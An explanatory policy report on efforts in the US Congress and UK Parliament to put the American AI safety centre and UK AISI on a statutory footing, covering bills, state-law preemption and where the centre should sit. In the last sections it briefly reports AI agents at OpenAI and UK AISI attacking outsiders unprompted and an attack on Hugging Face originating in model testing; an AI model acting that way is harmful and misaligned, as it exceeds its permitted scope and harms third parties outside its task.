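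In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to put the AI Safety Institute into law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that supporters of the Senate bill hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation, but it was left out of the annual defence bill. The civilian institute still has no statute. The NSA's AI Security Center, by contrast, got its legal basis through a defence bill, Lawfare notes.

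This year's defence bill is another opportunity to pass the centre's bill. The House has passed its version, but Senate Democrats blocked debate in July for reasons unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In November the two parties' leaders in the House supported adding limits on chip exports, Lau and colleagues reported. It is unclear whether the final text will also include the centre's bill.

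Neither party's leaders openly oppose codifying the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has called the centre an important part of the administration's AI agenda. The committee votes suggest that the obstacles are limited floor time and too few legislators who consider codification urgent.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a far broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Order 14409. The 269-page draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government.

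The draft would also have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it within the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private organisations that audit developers. Frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations, Transformer reported.

Licensing would discourage auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them, because the centre could take away a lenient auditor's licence. Audits may have some effect even if nobody has to act on them, since a company that ignored a written warning would find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. That effect would be weaker if the findings stayed private. The centre would need far more staff to license auditors, because judging their work requires knowing how to do it.

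The draft was split into smaller bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. They would have to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent audits.

### The dispute over state laws

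The draft had little chance in this Congress because it would have preempted (overridden) state laws on how developers build AI models. Preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in force. Trahan's office said the provision would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules.

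Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says conflicting state definitions and requirements are hardest on small businesses. His association estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

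Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Senate has also been reluctant to override the states, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

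On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, so this version has better prospects than the original, but companies would gain less from it because they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes.

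Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to the centre. Splitting the draft allowed the centre's bill to pass committee unanimously, but a combined package in December could tie the bill to the dispute again.

### Where the centre should sit

H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST, although Transformer described the bill as calling for the study. The study would cover only moves within the Commerce Department. Some legislators have considered moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State departments, partly because Commerce's job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault with American products.

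| Home | Mission | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement and voluntary standards | Normally publishes its work and relies on other agencies for much of the classified testing | Measurement, and close contact with the people who write guidelines |
| Elsewhere in Commerce | Economic growth and trade | Varies by office | Export controls, but testers would have to move from NIST |
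| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, energy and basic science | Long experience with classified work | National laboratories and supercomputers |
| Separate agency | Whatever Congress decides | Would need its own secure premises, or borrow them | Only the staff it inherits or hires |

The Energy Department has the strongest case on expertise, especially on nuclear and biological risks. But its laboratories already help the centre through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the centre doesn't have to move to the department to use them. The department also has commercial ties of its own through a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency would have its own budget, and its head would not report to a larger department, but it could spend its first years finding offices and hiring lawyers.

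NIST is the best place for a body that tests models, writes guidelines and publishes results, but a poor place for one that licenses auditors, because companies and standards committees cooperate with NIST partly on the understanding that it doesn't regulate them. Congress should therefore decide whether the centre will license auditors before deciding where to put it. Moving the centre without giving it new powers would take time and lose staff for little benefit.

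Other bills would spread related work across the government. One, introduced in November, would create a board inside CISA with no enforcement powers to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of models, including an unreleased one.

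### The British debate

In November 2024 UK AISI's leaders wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In its election manifesto that year, Labour had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By September 2026 neither had become law, and the government's AI update that month listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

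The committee's proposal goes well beyond giving UK AISI a basis in statute, because a regulator needs powers over companies, while a statute for the institute could simply protect its work. If ministers made UK AISI the regulator, developers might stop volunteering details of their weakest safeguards. A separate regulator could ask the institute for technical advice, but developers would still worry about what the institute passed on, and Parliament would have to settle in the law what it could share.

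The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is a more modest model. Ministers created it without a statute in 2010, and Parliament gave it one the following year. The law requires the office to publish its forecasts and gives it complete discretion over how it works. The chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. Similar provisions would let UK AISI publish results that embarrassed a minister or an investor, without giving it power over developers.

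The British government has less practical need to legislate than the American one, because UK AISI already has money, influence and a record of publishing. But it has them because successive ministers chose to support it. Legislating now, while the institute is popular, would be much easier than legislating after a minister had turned against it.

### The case for leaving them informal

The best argument against a statute is that legislators may assign a programme the wrong task. For example, the text of H.R. 9363 that went to the committee in June 2026 concentrated on attackers who misuse or tamper with models. Within weeks, agents at OpenAI and UK AISI had attacked outsiders without any human attacker directing them. The bill would still allow the centre to study such behaviour, because it includes a general duty to measure AI risks and lets the director define and update the list of systems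 the centre covers. A narrower law might have forced the centre to wait for Congress to amend it before studying such behaviour.

The risk of losing developers' trust is a weaker reason to avoid legislation. Companies may be more careful about what they share with a body that reports to Congress, because a hostile committee could demand its records. But three leading developers endorsed the 2024 House bill, which suggests that a statute alone doesn't worry them. Their endorsement is weak evidence of how they would react to a law with compulsory testing or penalties.

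Without a statute, the executive can also redirect a programme quickly. British ministers used this freedom well in 2023, but White House officials used it in 2026 to stop the US centre's reports. A short statute could keep most of the useful flexibility by requiring the body to exist and publish reports, while letting its director choose which risks to test.
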